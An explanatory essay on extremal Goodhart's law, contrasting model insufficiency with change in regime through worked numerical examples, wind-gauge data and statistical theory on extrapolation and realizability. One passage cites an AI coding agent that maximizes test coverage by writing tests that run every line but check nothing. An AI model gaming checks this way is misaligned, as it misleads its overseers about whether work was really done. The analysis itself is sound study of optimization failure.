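# Model insufficiency and change in regime: the two forms of extremal Goodhart

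## Proxies, selection and the extremal Goodhart effect

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone optimizes a measurable proxy for a goal they cannot measure directly, and the optimization pushes the system into unusual states where the proxy, which has tracked the goal well so far, no longer does. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, described the effect under this name in December 2017. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Garrabrant split it into two forms, model insufficiency and change in regime. They were concerned with economic regulation, public policy and machine learning, and thought the problem especially pressing for AI because the damage depends on how much optimizing power is applied to the proxy.

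Goodhart effects are named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984) looked back on the troublesome years after the UK monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. He remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people know a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their own categories do not match what Goodhart was originally discussing.

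A system can be in any of a set of states, and s stands for one of them. The goal G assigns each state a number, G(s), for how much the optimizer's owner wants it. The proxy, or metric, M assigns each state a number, M(s), which the owner can measure. The regulator, meaning whoever does the choosing, does not know G(s), so they pick a threshold c and admit only the states with M(s) ≥ c. For a basketball scout, the states are the players he might sign, G is how well each would play, M is height, and c might be 200 centimetres.

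Raising c is the simplest kind of selection pressure. Softer kinds leave every state possible but make the high-scoring ones more likely, as evolution does when each generation descends from the survivors of the last. In both cases the regulator chooses among states without changing them.

Garrabrant's post of December 2017 listed four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail its owner:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
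- **Extremal:** selection leads to states where the relationship between proxy and goal differs from the one people observed in ordinary states.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes to raise the proxy by a route that does not also raise the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with a different goal takes advantage of the regulator's reliance on the proxy.

The first two arise from selection alone. They are also the easiest pair to confuse, because in both the regulator gets less of the goal than the proxy indicated.

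### Disappointment and reversal

Suppose that the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and that the goal and the noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. A state with proxy value M then has an average goal value of 0.8M, so the regulator can expect 1.6 at M = 2 and 3.2 at M = 4. If he takes the proxy at face value, he will overestimate the goal by an average of 0.4 at M = 2 and 0.8 at M = 4. The state at M = 4 is still the better choice, because the expected goal value keeps rising with the proxy however strongly he selects. Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four mechanisms, but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears wherever the proxy and the goal are not identical.

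In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that when the goal and the noise are both normal and the goal varies more than the noise, the expected goal grows in proportion to the threshold without limit as the threshold rises. Meanwhile, the correlation between M and G among the admitted states falls toward zero. This loss of correlation is mostly harmless, because the admitted states all have nearly the same M, so the remaining differences in G have little to do with M. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law.

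A regulator who knows the distribution of the noise can sometimes do better still. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant imagine a goal with a variance of 1 and a measurement that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A reading of 12 or −8 then almost certainly means a goal of 2, so the regulator can remove nearly all of the noise.

In the extremal case, strong selection can leave the regulator with less of the goal than moderate selection would. Garrabrant's plainest illustration appears in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a version of his list that he later replaced. The proxy, U, is a whole number drawn evenly from 0 to 1000, and the goal, V, is the remainder when U is divided by 1000. V therefore equals U everywhere except at U = 1000, where V is 0. Because this exception is only one of 1,001 points, it barely lowers the correlation,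 which is about 0.994. With no selection, the average V is 499. Keeping only values of U at or above 900 raises the average to 940. With a threshold of 990 it falls to 904, and at 999 it falls to 499.5. At 1000, only the exception remains, so the average is 0.

Garrabrant's other example, which he carried over into the December post, has no planted bad point. Let U and V be two correlated normal variables, restricted to the circle U² + V² < n. Points usually follow the correlation, but none can fall outside the circle. We then draw k points and keep the one with the largest U.

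While k is small, the winner sits well inside the circle and the correlation governs: a larger U brings, on average, a larger V. As k grows the winner moves outward until the edge gets in the way. At a given U, the value of V can be at most √(n − U²), and this allowance shrinks to nothing as U approaches √n. With enough samples the winner therefore lies close to U = √n and V = 0. (Garrabrant's text puts the end point at U = n, which is a slip, since the circle has radius √n.)

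An example with n = 9, and so a radius of 3, shows the turn. Before the cut, U and V each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

| U of the winner | Average V predicted from the correlation | Largest V the circle allows | Actual average V | Points with a larger U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.83 | 0.80 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 1.44 | 1 in 85 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 1 in 1,800 |
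| 2.9 | 2.32 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1 in a million |
| 2.99 | 2.39 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1 in 230 million |

The average V peaks at about 1.45, when U is near 2.1. A search through a hundred points typically ends near this peak, so someone who tested the proxy on searches of up to a hundred points would see only improvement as the searches grew. A search through a million points ends near U = 2.9, with a lower V than a search through ten points.

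If regressional failure is the only concern, the regulator should still take the option with the highest proxy value. When extremal failure is a concern, Garrabrant recommends an option whose proxy value is high but not so high that the option belongs to a different domain. One way to do that is quantilization, which picks at random from the better options.

A failure is not necessarily extremal just because more optimization makes things worse. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which still uses Garrabrant's labels, does define extremal Goodhart that way, as a failure in which pushing the proxy past a threshold makes outcomes worse. One of its examples is an AI coding agent that is told to maximize test coverage and writes tests that run every line but check nothing.

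Ordinary noise can also produce a reversal if it has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied noise of this kind that was independent of the goal, with the goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold rose, the expected goal first climbed, then fell sharply, and finally settled at the value it has with no selection at all. This happens because a huge proxy value nearly always comes from a huge error, and the error carries no information about the goal. They estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may already be doing harm once the regulator selects more strictly than the top 49 per cent. At a correlation of 0.99, the figure is 14 per cent. Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption of independence. In their example, large errors tend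 to accompany low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

So the claim that regressional Goodhart is benign holds for normal noise but not for noise in general. Manheim and Garrabrant define the extremal effect as selection into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, regardless of the size or direction of the loss. Even under their definition, the border between the regressional and extremal effects is somewhat blurred. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the same rule, goal plus noise, applies at every value of M, yet a straight line fitted to the ordinary cases would badly mispredict the extreme ones.

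### The basketball example

The best-known illustration came from a commenter called Unnamed, who used the correlation between height and basketball ability to distinguish the two mechanisms in a comment on the December 2017 post. The best player in the world at the time, going by the NBA's award for most valuable player, was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres) tall. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be pretty good, though not good enough for the NBA. This is regressional Goodhart, because height helps but the tallest candidate is still not the best one.

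Unnamed chose Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, as the example for the extremal case. According to Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow*, he measured 2.72 metres in June 1940. His overgrown pituitary gland produced too much growth hormone, and he walked with leg braces and a stick. He died that July, at 22, after a badly fitted brace caused a blister that became infected. Garrabrant adopted the example. MIRI's *New paper*, the March 2018 announcement of his work with Manheim, includes it and gives similar examples for the remaining mechanisms: a person who wants to grow taller takes up basketball (causal), and hopefuls lie about their height (adversarial).

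A scout who sets c at 200 centimetres gets a pool of promising players, but one who sets it at 270 gets only one man in recorded history, and he could barely walk. The scout could not have predicted this from the records of ordinary tall players. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant stress this lack of warning. They liken regressional failure to interpolation, which is estimating within the range of the data, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which is estimating beyond it. Under weak optimization, they write, the proxy may show no sign of breaking down. They expect regressional failure to appear at the lowest levels of optimization, followed by causal, then extremal, then adversarial failure, so a developer who has dealt with the early kinds has little reason to feel safe about the later ones.

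One objection to extremal Goodhart is that it is too close to extrapolation to need its own name. A commenter raised roughly this objection with Garrabrant over another of his examples, the human taste for sugar. Humans evolved this taste when sugar was scarce and went along with nutrition. They then got very good at obtaining sugar, ate far too much and became less healthy. The commenter did not think that extrapolating beyond one's data should count as a Goodhart effect, and wanted to keep the term for cases like artificial sweeteners, where sweetness no longer indicates calories even within the familiar range.

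Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between the training data and the world is not enough. His criterion is that the new situation must differ from the old one because the proxy is large, and the proxy must be large because somebody is optimizing for it. When both hold, the optimization itself has caused the proxy to fail. A scout who applies his rule about height to a league of twelve-year-olds has gone outside his data, but not because he selected for height. The same is true if he happens to meet Wadlow in the street and misjudges him. But if he searches the whole world for the tallest man, he will find Wadlow every time, and the harder he searches, the more certain the mistake becomes. This seems the right place to draw the line, because ordinary extrapolation errors can occur anywhere, while a regulator who keeps raising c makes this kind of error increasingly likely.

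The criterion determines when a breakdown counts as extremal Goodhart, but it doesn't explain why the relationship should break at the extremes. The 2017 post offers little explanation beyond the remark that patterns tend to break at simple joints, one of which is a very large proxy value. Its examples suggest different causes. In the truncated normal, a limit on what is possible overrides the correlation. Sugar is beneficial up to a point and harmful beyond it, so anyone who had seen only small amounts would be wrong about the shape of the curve. Wadlow's height came from a disease that few other tall men have. Manheim and Garrabrant tried to fill this gap by distinguishing two forms. In the first, the regulator's picture of the relationship was only ever an approximation, and its error grows outside the range where he learned it. In the second, the picture was right for that range, but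 a different relationship holds beyond it.

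## The case for two kinds of failure

### Model insufficiency

In model insufficiency, the relationship the owner has learned is approximately accurate in the ordinary region, and selection pressure moves the system away from that region until the approximation breaks down. The owner may have had too few observations to find the true relationship, or may have preferred a simpler measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give this formula:

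M = G(s) + G′(s)

They do not define G′, but it seems to stand for the error of the approximation, which depends on the state s and is small in the ordinary region but large outside it. (The prime presumably does not mark a derivative, which would have no role here.) Their formula for regressional Goodhart looks similar, with normally distributed noise in place of G′. Unlike that noise, which has no pattern for the owner to learn, G′ has a definite value in every state, so a better model could remove it. They therefore blame this failure on simplification and see no fundamental obstacle to building an accurate enough estimator.

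They also assume that the true relationship is the same inside and outside the observed range. The owner has difficulty because a short stretch of a curve looks much like a straight line, and many formulas fit that stretch about equally well.

Their public policy example describes no particular policy. Officials simplify a relationship to use it as a measure, and overlook how selection pressure will affect the simplification. In their machine learning example, which is more precise, a learner assumes that a relationship is a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection on the learned proxy then leads to a region where those terms matter.

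Suppose that the true relationship is G = M − 0.02M², and that the owner has observed it only for values of M from 0 to 5. If the owner uses M itself as the estimate of G, then G′ is 0.02M², which is at most 0.5 in the observed range. The best-fitting straight line, roughly G = 0.08 + 0.9M, does better and is never wrong by more than 0.08 in that range.

| M | True goal | Line's prediction | Overestimate |
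|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 22.6 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| 60 | −12.0 | 54.1 | 66.1 |

The goal peaks at 12.5 when M is 25. At M = 50 the owner has lost everything gained since M = 0, and at M = 60 the goal is −12. The line keeps sloping upward, so an owner who trusts it will never see a reason to stop. A single formula holds throughout, so nothing in the world changes at 5, 25 or 50. The formula always included the squared term, but the term was too small to notice when M was low.

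Manheim later gave a more physical example in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*. Engineers keep cutting a rocket's weight to make it cheaper. The rocket performs well in their tests but fails in a situation they did not test, because the cuts left a structural weakness. Manheim calls this extremal model insufficiency. The engineers may have tested real rockets rather than simulated ones, so even direct tests can produce an insufficient model if they cover too few conditions.

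The rocket also fits a slightly different definition of model insufficiency from the original one. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes it as a model omitting factors that dominate the system's behaviour after optimization. The model in the polynomial example omits a term in M itself, while the one in the rocket example omits a separate factor, the strength of the structure, which hardly matters while every design has material to spare.

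### Change in regime

In the second subtype the owner has made no error about the ordinary region. The proxy may relate to the goal differently in different regions, and selection on the proxy carries the system into a region where the learned relationship does not hold. The formula has two parts:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

Here a is the boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant do not define x and y either. On the simplest reading, x and y are constants, so the goal differs from the proxy by one fixed amount below the boundary and another above it. They could also be random errors with different distributions on the two sides, which would make the formula more flexible.

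Both of the paper's examples concern wind. In one, a gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the relationship between measured wind speed and wind damage is different at and above that limit. If G is the true wind speed, y is larger than x, because the wind is stronger than the gauge reads. Someone who wants a windy site would get even more wind than expected, possibly more than the equipment can stand.

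Hurricane Katrina produced a real case of a gauge reading low at the extremes. In *Hurricane Katrina Winds Measured by a Buoy-Mounted Sonic Anemometer*, Howden, Gilhousen and colleagues (2008) compared two wind gauges on one buoy in the northern Gulf of Mexico, one with a propeller and one that used sound. In earlier wind-tunnel tests, the propeller gauge had an average error below 0.5 per cent, while the sonic gauge read 3 per cent low. The two agreed closely in ordinary weather over the next eight months. In winds above about 15 metres per second, however, the propeller gauge read progressively lower than the sonic gauge, until it broke at about 20 metres per second. Strong winds and waves were tilting the buoy, and only the sonic gauge's readings were corrected for tilt. The operators had followed standard practice in leaving the propeller gauge uncorrected, because an earlier study had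 concluded that tilt would not matter until waves reached 11 metres. The discrepancy appeared even though the waves never got that high.

Nobody was selecting for high wind, so this was not a Goodhart effect. The readings still followed the pattern in the paper's example, and the gauge that later went wrong had done better in the tests. But the gap between the gauges widened as the buoy tilted further, so a constant y would describe it only roughly.

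The other example in the paper is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The boundary layer is the lowest part of the atmosphere, often about a kilometre deep, where the ground directly affects the air. Close to the ground, average wind speed grows roughly with the logarithm of height. Above the layer, friction with the ground no longer matters much, and the wind depends mainly on pressure differences and the Earth's rotation. A planner who learned the correct rule from masts near the ground could still be wrong about the wind speed at a site above the layer.

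In the boundary-layer example, different processes generate the wind on the two sides of the boundary. In the gauge example, the wind obeys the same physics throughout, and only the measurement goes wrong. "A different causal regime" would therefore describe only some cases of this subtype. Robert Wadlow's case is like the boundary layer, because a different process produced his height and the tape measure still worked.

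With constants, the formula produces a milder failure than one might expect, because the goal still rises with the proxy on each side of the boundary a. Suppose a is 10, x is 0 and y is −8. The goal equals the proxy up to M = 10, then drops to 3 at M = 11. From there it rises one unit for each unit of M and is back to 10 at M = 18. An owner who stops at 15 does worse than one who stops at 10, but an owner who reaches 30 does better than both, with a goal value of 22.

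A collapse lasts only if the relationship above the boundary differs in its slope or noise as well as its level. If G were 20 − M above the boundary, it would fall by one unit for every further unit of M and reach 0 at M = 20. If G averaged 2 regardless of M, with random variation around that average, selection beyond the boundary would bring no benefit.

Manheim uses a change of slope in one of his later models. Several agents each control one quantity. The goal equals a base value plus the total of these quantities up to a threshold, and the base value minus the total beyond it. With a base of 20 and a threshold of 10, the goal is 30 at the threshold but falls to 9 at a total of 11 and 8 at a total of 12. He illustrates this with overfishing. Each group of fishers sees only the fish in its own region, but once the total catch passes a certain level, the whole population collapses and recovers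 very slowly.

Manheim gives a more everyday example in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*. Someone tries to fill a cup by getting the water level near the top. Pouring more water makes the cup fuller until the water reaches the brim, and after that it spills. He calls this a regime change. Measuring more precisely how the level rises in a half-full cup would not reveal where the brim is.

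### The border with causal Goodhart

A person who wants to catch more water might also move the cup beside a wall and break it against the wall. Manheim calls this causal Goodhart. It can happen when the water is nowhere near the brim, and he stresses that it takes little optimization pressure. The failure comes from manipulating a new variable, here the cup's position, and breaking something the old relationship depended on.

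Manheim and Garrabrant drew the line between selection and intervention. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. A large number of windmills in one area can change the wind speed enough to invalidate the model. This can happen even if the regulator had no misunderstanding or uncertainty beforehand. If the regulator had only ranked the sites by wind speed, the ranking would have stayed correct. In model insufficiency and change in regime, by contrast, the high-scoring states would disappoint the owner even if the owner found them rather than produced them.

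The cup example fits this older boundary less well. Pouring water and moving the cup are both interventions, yet Manheim classes the overfilled cup as extremal. In that example, he seems to be testing whether the person pushes a familiar variable to an extreme or disturbs something else in the process. Both tests give the same result for the windmills, because the wind is a given in the model and the construction changes it.

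A failure can come from ignorance of causes without being causal. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, his 2018 companion to the paper, Manheim distinguishes misunderstanding the causal structure, which can lead to regressional or extremal failure, from taking an action that changes it. His example of the latter is a campaign to protect crops by removing the birds that eat them. The birds also eat other pests, so removing them changes what happens to the crops. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, Mateusz makes a similar three-way split between a relationship that someone learned wrongly, one that they learned correctly but that did not hold in new conditions, and one that their own intervention broke.

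### What ordinary data can reveal

The strongest argument for keeping the two extremal subtypes apart is that they differ in what an owner could find out before the failure. With model insufficiency, better data from the ordinary region can reveal the curvature that a straight line misses, but with a change in regime, the owner can't learn y from any data below the boundary a.

In the example of the curve, suppose the owner pays for careful assessments of the goal at values of M spread evenly from 0 to 5, and each assessment has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The owner then fits a quadratic formula. With 100 assessments, the standard error of the squared term's coefficient is about 0.027. The true coefficient is only 0.02 in size, so the owner cannot tell the curve from a line. With 10,000 assessments, the standard error falls to 0.0027, and the owner can place the peak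 of the goal between M = 20 and M = 33 with 95 per cent confidence. A million assessments narrow this to between 24.4 and 25.6, so the owner knows where to stop without having seen any state above M = 5.

In the regime example, the owner could use a million equally noisy assessments from below M = 10 to estimate x to within about 0.001. The owner would still learn nothing about y, because the data would look the same if y were −8, 0 or 8, or if there were no boundary.

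The economist Charles Manski had already described this contrast in general terms in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992). He separates statistical problems, which are worst when the sample is small, from identification problems, which would remain even with a sample of unlimited size. He argues that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make but do not enable them to make new kinds. Researchers can use standard statistical tests to detect a model's errors within the observed range, but he calls failure outside that range "inherently not detectable". Model insufficiency is a statistical problem if one formula of a known kind holds everywhere, while a change in regime is an identification problem.

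Manski argues that continuity, meaning the relationship has no sudden jumps, doesn't limit how far the goal can move over any given distance outside the observed range. Continuity implies that the goal just outside the range is close to its value just inside, but gives no scale for "close". The owner needs an assumption about the form of the relationship as a whole. When two models fit the same data but disagree outside its range, researchers can only judge which is more plausible or gather new data where the models disagree.

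Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make one such assumption explicit. They assume that a function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the observed range than inside it, and use this to calculate upper and lower bounds on the function's values outside that range. The second derivative of the example curve is −0.04 everywhere. If an owner applies the assumption to the second derivative and has enough data to know the curve exactly from 0 to 5, the upper and lower bounds both equal the true curve at every value of M.

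In the regime example, an owner with perfect knowledge of everything below the boundary sees a slope of exactly 1 and no curvature. The bounds again meet, but at M = 11 they give a goal value of 11, when the true value is 3. The error arises because the sudden drop violates the method's assumption. The owner cannot detect this violation from the data below the boundary, and the narrow bounds may give them false confidence.

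They could learn of it in other ways. Pfister and Bühlmann list knowledge of the underlying mechanism, along with a fixed formula or a general property such as smoothness, among the assumptions that can make extrapolation possible. Such knowledge is available in both of the paper's wind examples. The makers of a gauge know what speeds they designed it for, and a meteorologist knows that the boundary layer has a top. A planner with this knowledge can avoid the unfamiliar region, or take measurements there before relying on the old relationship, instead of wasting money on more readings from ordinary weather.

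The subtypes also differ in how much warning an owner gets when increasing M in small steps and checking the goal each time. In the curve example, the line predicts 9.1 at M = 10, but the owner finds 8. At M = 15 it predicts 13.6, but the owner finds 10.5. The goal is still rising at this point, so the owner has time to stop. In the regime example, every check up to M = 10 agrees with the prediction, and the next whole step lowers the goal by 7 units. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. That describes the regime example well, but not the curve. Manheim also writes in his companion post that people need to detect "regime changes or increasing misalignment of the metric". The contrast is not absolute, since the propeller gauge's error grew gradually, and a polynomial with a high enough power can turn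 down very steeply.

The argument from ordinary data has a more serious limit. To locate the curve's peak from data below M = 5, its owner would have to assume that the same quadratic formula also held above 5, and no number of assessments below 5 could confirm that assumption.

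## The case for one kind of failure

The opposing view starts from that assumption. If no data from the ordinary region can confirm what happens outside it, every owner who extrapolates relies on a model, and every extremal failure means the model was wrong. A relationship that changes at a boundary is still one relationship, so an owner who missed the boundary had an insufficient model, just like an owner who missed a bend.

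### One equation for both

The regime formula fits on a single line:

G = M + x + (y − x) · D

Here D is a switch that equals 0 up to the boundary a and 1 above it. Econometricians routinely use such switches to combine two regimes in one equation. *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation* (Hansen, 2000) does this with two regression equations, one for each side of a threshold. The regime example then becomes G = M − 8D, while the curve is G = M − 0.02M². In both cases, an owner who uses M as the estimate of G has left out one term. The examples differ only in the size of that term in the ordinary region, where it is small for the curve and exactly zero for the regime example.

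Even that difference can disappear. Suppose the switch is a steep but smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−5(M − 10))), which passes through one half at M = 10 and reaches 0.993 at M = 11. The goal still collapses, to about 3.05 at M = 11, but one smooth formula now holds everywhere, so the 2018 definitions, read literally, make this model insufficiency. Below M = 5 the missing term never exceeds about one ten-billionth. If each assessment of the goal has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the owner would need some 20 billion billion assessments at M = 5 to reduce the standard error to that size, so in practice this owner is no better off than one who faces a true jump.

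Several people have said something close to the one-kind view without arguing that the subtypes should merge. A commenter on Garrabrant's 2017 post thought his extremal examples really illustrated "Nonlinear Goodhart", because people observe correlations over a small range and any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough range. Manheim wrote in 2019 that extremal Goodhart "is always a model failure", but in the next sentence he named insufficient accuracy and regime change as two ways it can happen. Mateusz Bagiński, writing up ideas by Justin Shovelain in 2025, called extremal Goodhart "a special case of functional error", meaning a mistake about how one quantity depends on others. He was classifying Garrabrant's four original kinds, not the two subtypes.

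Both subtypes involve a wrong model, but that is a weak reason to merge them. Shovelain and Bagiński trace all Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs about causal relationships, since someone who knew every relevant fact could in principle work out the best action. If sharing a wrong model were enough to merge subtypes, regressional, causal and adversarial Goodhart would have to merge as well.

### Curves, causes and sugar

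A better reason is that Manheim and Garrabrant do not apply the distinction consistently. In their section on extremal Goodhart, they treat missing higher-order polynomial terms, which are nonlinear, as model insufficiency. Later they discuss a regulator who overlooks an additional cause, X, so that the goal depends on X plus the metric. If X behaves like the random error the regulator already expected, regressional Goodhart gets worse. If X has some other distribution, the problem is model insufficiency. But "if X contains some nonlinearity, it is a regime change". They say their earlier extremal examples are of these types.

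A squared term is nonlinear. If −0.02M² takes the place of X, the curve counts as a change in regime under the later passage and as model insufficiency under the earlier one. Perhaps X is meant to be a separate cause that has no effect until it passes some level. That would remove the conflict, but the paper does not say so.

Manheim and Garrabrant also use "regime" in another way. Suppose that X influences both the metric and the goal, which have no other connection. Among cases with the same value of X, the metric gives no information about the goal, so a regulator who selects only those cases loses the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant say this resembles extremal Goodhart "since the regime changed". But the regulator has only narrowed the set of cases. The metric has crossed no boundary, and every formula is the same as before.

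Garrabrant's example of the taste for sugar fits either subtype, depending on how it is described. If the benefit of sugar follows a single curve that rises and later falls, as Garrabrant suggested when defending the example, a taste formed on the rising part is an insufficient model. But one could also say that sugar relieves an energy shortage until the body has enough, and that further sugar does harm through different processes. On this description, the taste was right under scarcity, and abundance changed the regime.

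The choice between these descriptions is partly factual. If the curve bends all the way along, each extra portion helps slightly less than the last even when food is scarce, and a careful enough study of hungry people could detect this decline. The study would find no decline if the benefit rises in a straight line until the body has enough. But with realistic measurement error, researchers might be unable to tell a gentle bend from a straight line, so they could agree on all the available data and still disagree about the subtype.

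### Realizability

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant adopt the four mechanisms from the 2018 paper but treat extremal Goodhart as a single failure of extrapolation, without the subtypes. They think Bayesian reasoning solves the problem in principle. The owner would assign a probability to each possible relationship between proxy and goal, including those that turn bad at the extremes, and choose the state with the highest expected goal value.

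Suppose an owner has to choose between M = 10 and M = 11 in the regime example, and assigns probability p to a drop of 8 just above 10. The expected goal at M = 11 is 11 − 8p, which is less than 10 whenever p exceeds 1/8. An owner who thinks the drop is that likely stays at 10, even without having seen it.

The remedy requires the owner's prior, the beliefs the owner starts with, to give the true environment some probability. Demski and Garrabrant call this realizability. If p is zero, nothing the owner sees can raise it. Without realizability, they write, beliefs may oscillate forever, probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad.

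A Bayesian's predictions are still guaranteed never to be much worse in total than those of any hypothesis in the prior. For a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the extra logarithmic loss is at most about 7 over the whole run of observations. But the guarantee covers only the hypotheses the owner considered. If they are all straight lines, an owner who does as well as the best of them will still be badly wrong about the curve at M = 50.

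Demski and Garrabrant consider realizability an even greater concern for extremal Goodhart than for regressional Goodhart. A strong search finds the proposals that look best according to the prior, and a proposal can look best because the prior leaves out whatever is wrong with it. They also argue that an agent is smaller than the environment it is in and cannot hold an exact model of it, so the truth will usually be missing from its hypotheses. They offer quantilization as a partial answer.

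The most persuasive version of the one-kind view is that an owner who considers only straight lines has left out both the curve and the drop, and that the failure in each case follows from this omission.

### What the owner is willing to rule out

In both examples, the owner lacks realizability because the true relationship is missing from the hypothesis class, the set of relationships the owner can consider. Adding it lets only one of the owners learn the truth from ordinary data. Once the class includes quadratic formulas, data from the ordinary region increasingly favour the true curve over a straight line. Adding drops above M = 10 doesn't help, because ordinary data look the same with or without a drop, so Bayes' rule leaves p unchanged.

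How much the owner can learn from ordinary data depends on the size of the class. Suppose again that the curve is the truth and the owner assesses the goal at values of M spread evenly from 0 to 5, with the same random error as before. The table gives the typical error in the owner's estimate of the goal at M = 25, where the true value is 12.5.

| Relationships the owner considers | Error after 10,000 assessments | Error after 1 million |
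|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Polynomials up to M² | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Polynomials up to M³ | 24 | 2.4 |
| Polynomials up to M⁴ | 427 | 43 |
| Any relationship at all | No limit | No limit |

If the owner considers only straight lines, more data do not help, because the true relationship is not a straight line. The next three classes all include the true relationship, and the error falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in data. But each extra power of M makes the same data much less informative about the extremes. An owner who allows powers up to M⁴ would need about 100 billion assessments to match the accuracy that an owner who stops at M² gets from a million. An owner who allows any relationship learns nothing about M = 25, because for every relationship that fits the ordinary data, there is another that agrees with it up to M = 5 but takes a different value at 25.

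The line between the subtypes therefore depends on the hypothesis class. An owner who assumes the curve is quadratic has a problem that more data can solve, while an owner who assumes nothing about the same curve faces something like a change in regime. This partly supports the view that there is only one kind of failure, but the distinction is still meaningful because anyone who extrapolates has to adopt some restricted class.

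### Misspecified models and structural breaks

Statisticians draw a similar distinction. They call a model misspecified when no version of it matches the truth. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the true relationship is not linear, the best-fitting straight line depends on where the inputs fall. The best line for the same example curve has a slope of 0.9 when M runs from 0 to 5, 0.8 when it runs from 0 to 10, and 0 when it runs from 0 to 50.

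Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but their relationship to the output stays the same. Covariate shift does little harm if the hypothesis class contains the true relationship. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, standard estimation from the old inputs alone finds the best predictor for the new ones, with a loss that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that if the model is misspecified, the same method finds the best fit for the old inputs, which can be drastically wrong for the new ones. The usual correction gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs, but an owner who has never seen a state above M = 5 has no such cases.

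In a structural break, by contrast, the relationship changes. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes the standard model, in which the coefficients of a regression change at several unknown dates. The researcher divides the sample into periods in every permissible way and keeps the division with the smallest total squared error. Each period must contain some minimum share of the sample, so the method can find a break only when there are data from both sides of it, and an owner who is still below the boundary has data from only one side.

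The new relationship may have a different form from the old one. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) distinguishes breaks where the old model still holds with new parameter values from breaks where no parameter values make it hold. If the model is "the proxy plus a constant", a drop of 8 belongs to the first group, because a new constant corrects for it. If the goal starts to fall as the proxy rises, the break belongs to the second group, because no constant can make the model fit.

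The one-kind argument also arises in econometrics. Koop and Potter (1998), in *Are Apparent Findings of Nonlinearity Due to Structural Instability*, concede in a footnote that a structurally unstable model is formally nonlinear. They still distinguish the two, because in what they call a nonlinear model, past data at least partly predict when the behaviour will change, whereas in an unstable model the coefficients drift in ways that past data do not predict. An economy that responds differently after growth falls below a threshold is an example of the nonlinear kind.

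Koop and Potter's results show how easily researchers can confuse the two. For US inflation from 1947 to 1998, a threshold model beat a linear one by a factor of about 10, but when they added a model with drifting coefficients, it received virtually all of the probability. For British industrial production from 1701 to 1992, they could not reach a firm conclusion because the drifting-coefficient model received 61 per cent of the probability, the threshold model 37 per cent and the linear model 2 per cent.

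A change in regime, in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, can count as either instability or threshold nonlinearity, depending on what data the owner has. Until the owner has data from above the boundary, the data contain no sign of the change, which for Koop and Potter is the mark of instability. After that, the value of M predicts which relationship applies, so the change is a threshold nonlinearity.

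### Learning failures and transfer failures

Shovelain and Bagiński put all of extremal Goodhart under one heading, but part of the distinction between model insufficiency and change in regime reappears elsewhere in their typology. They first sort errors by whether they concern which variables affect which (structure), how they do so (function), or how the random influences behave (randomness). They then sort the same errors by origin. A belief that was wrong from the start is a learning failure, one that went out of date before the agent acted is a transfer failure, and one that the agent's own action made wrong is a non-interference failure.

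Model insufficiency looks like a failure to learn the right function. One of the paper's examples is the old theory that an animal's resting energy use grows with the 2/3 power of its mass. Max Kleiber's observations in the 1930s pointed to the 3/4 power instead. For an animal 10 times as heavy as another, the two rules predict 4.6 and 5.6 times the energy use, and for one 10,000 times as heavy, 464 and 1,000 times. A change in regime looks more like a transfer failure, because the owner learned something correct that did not carry over to the new regime.

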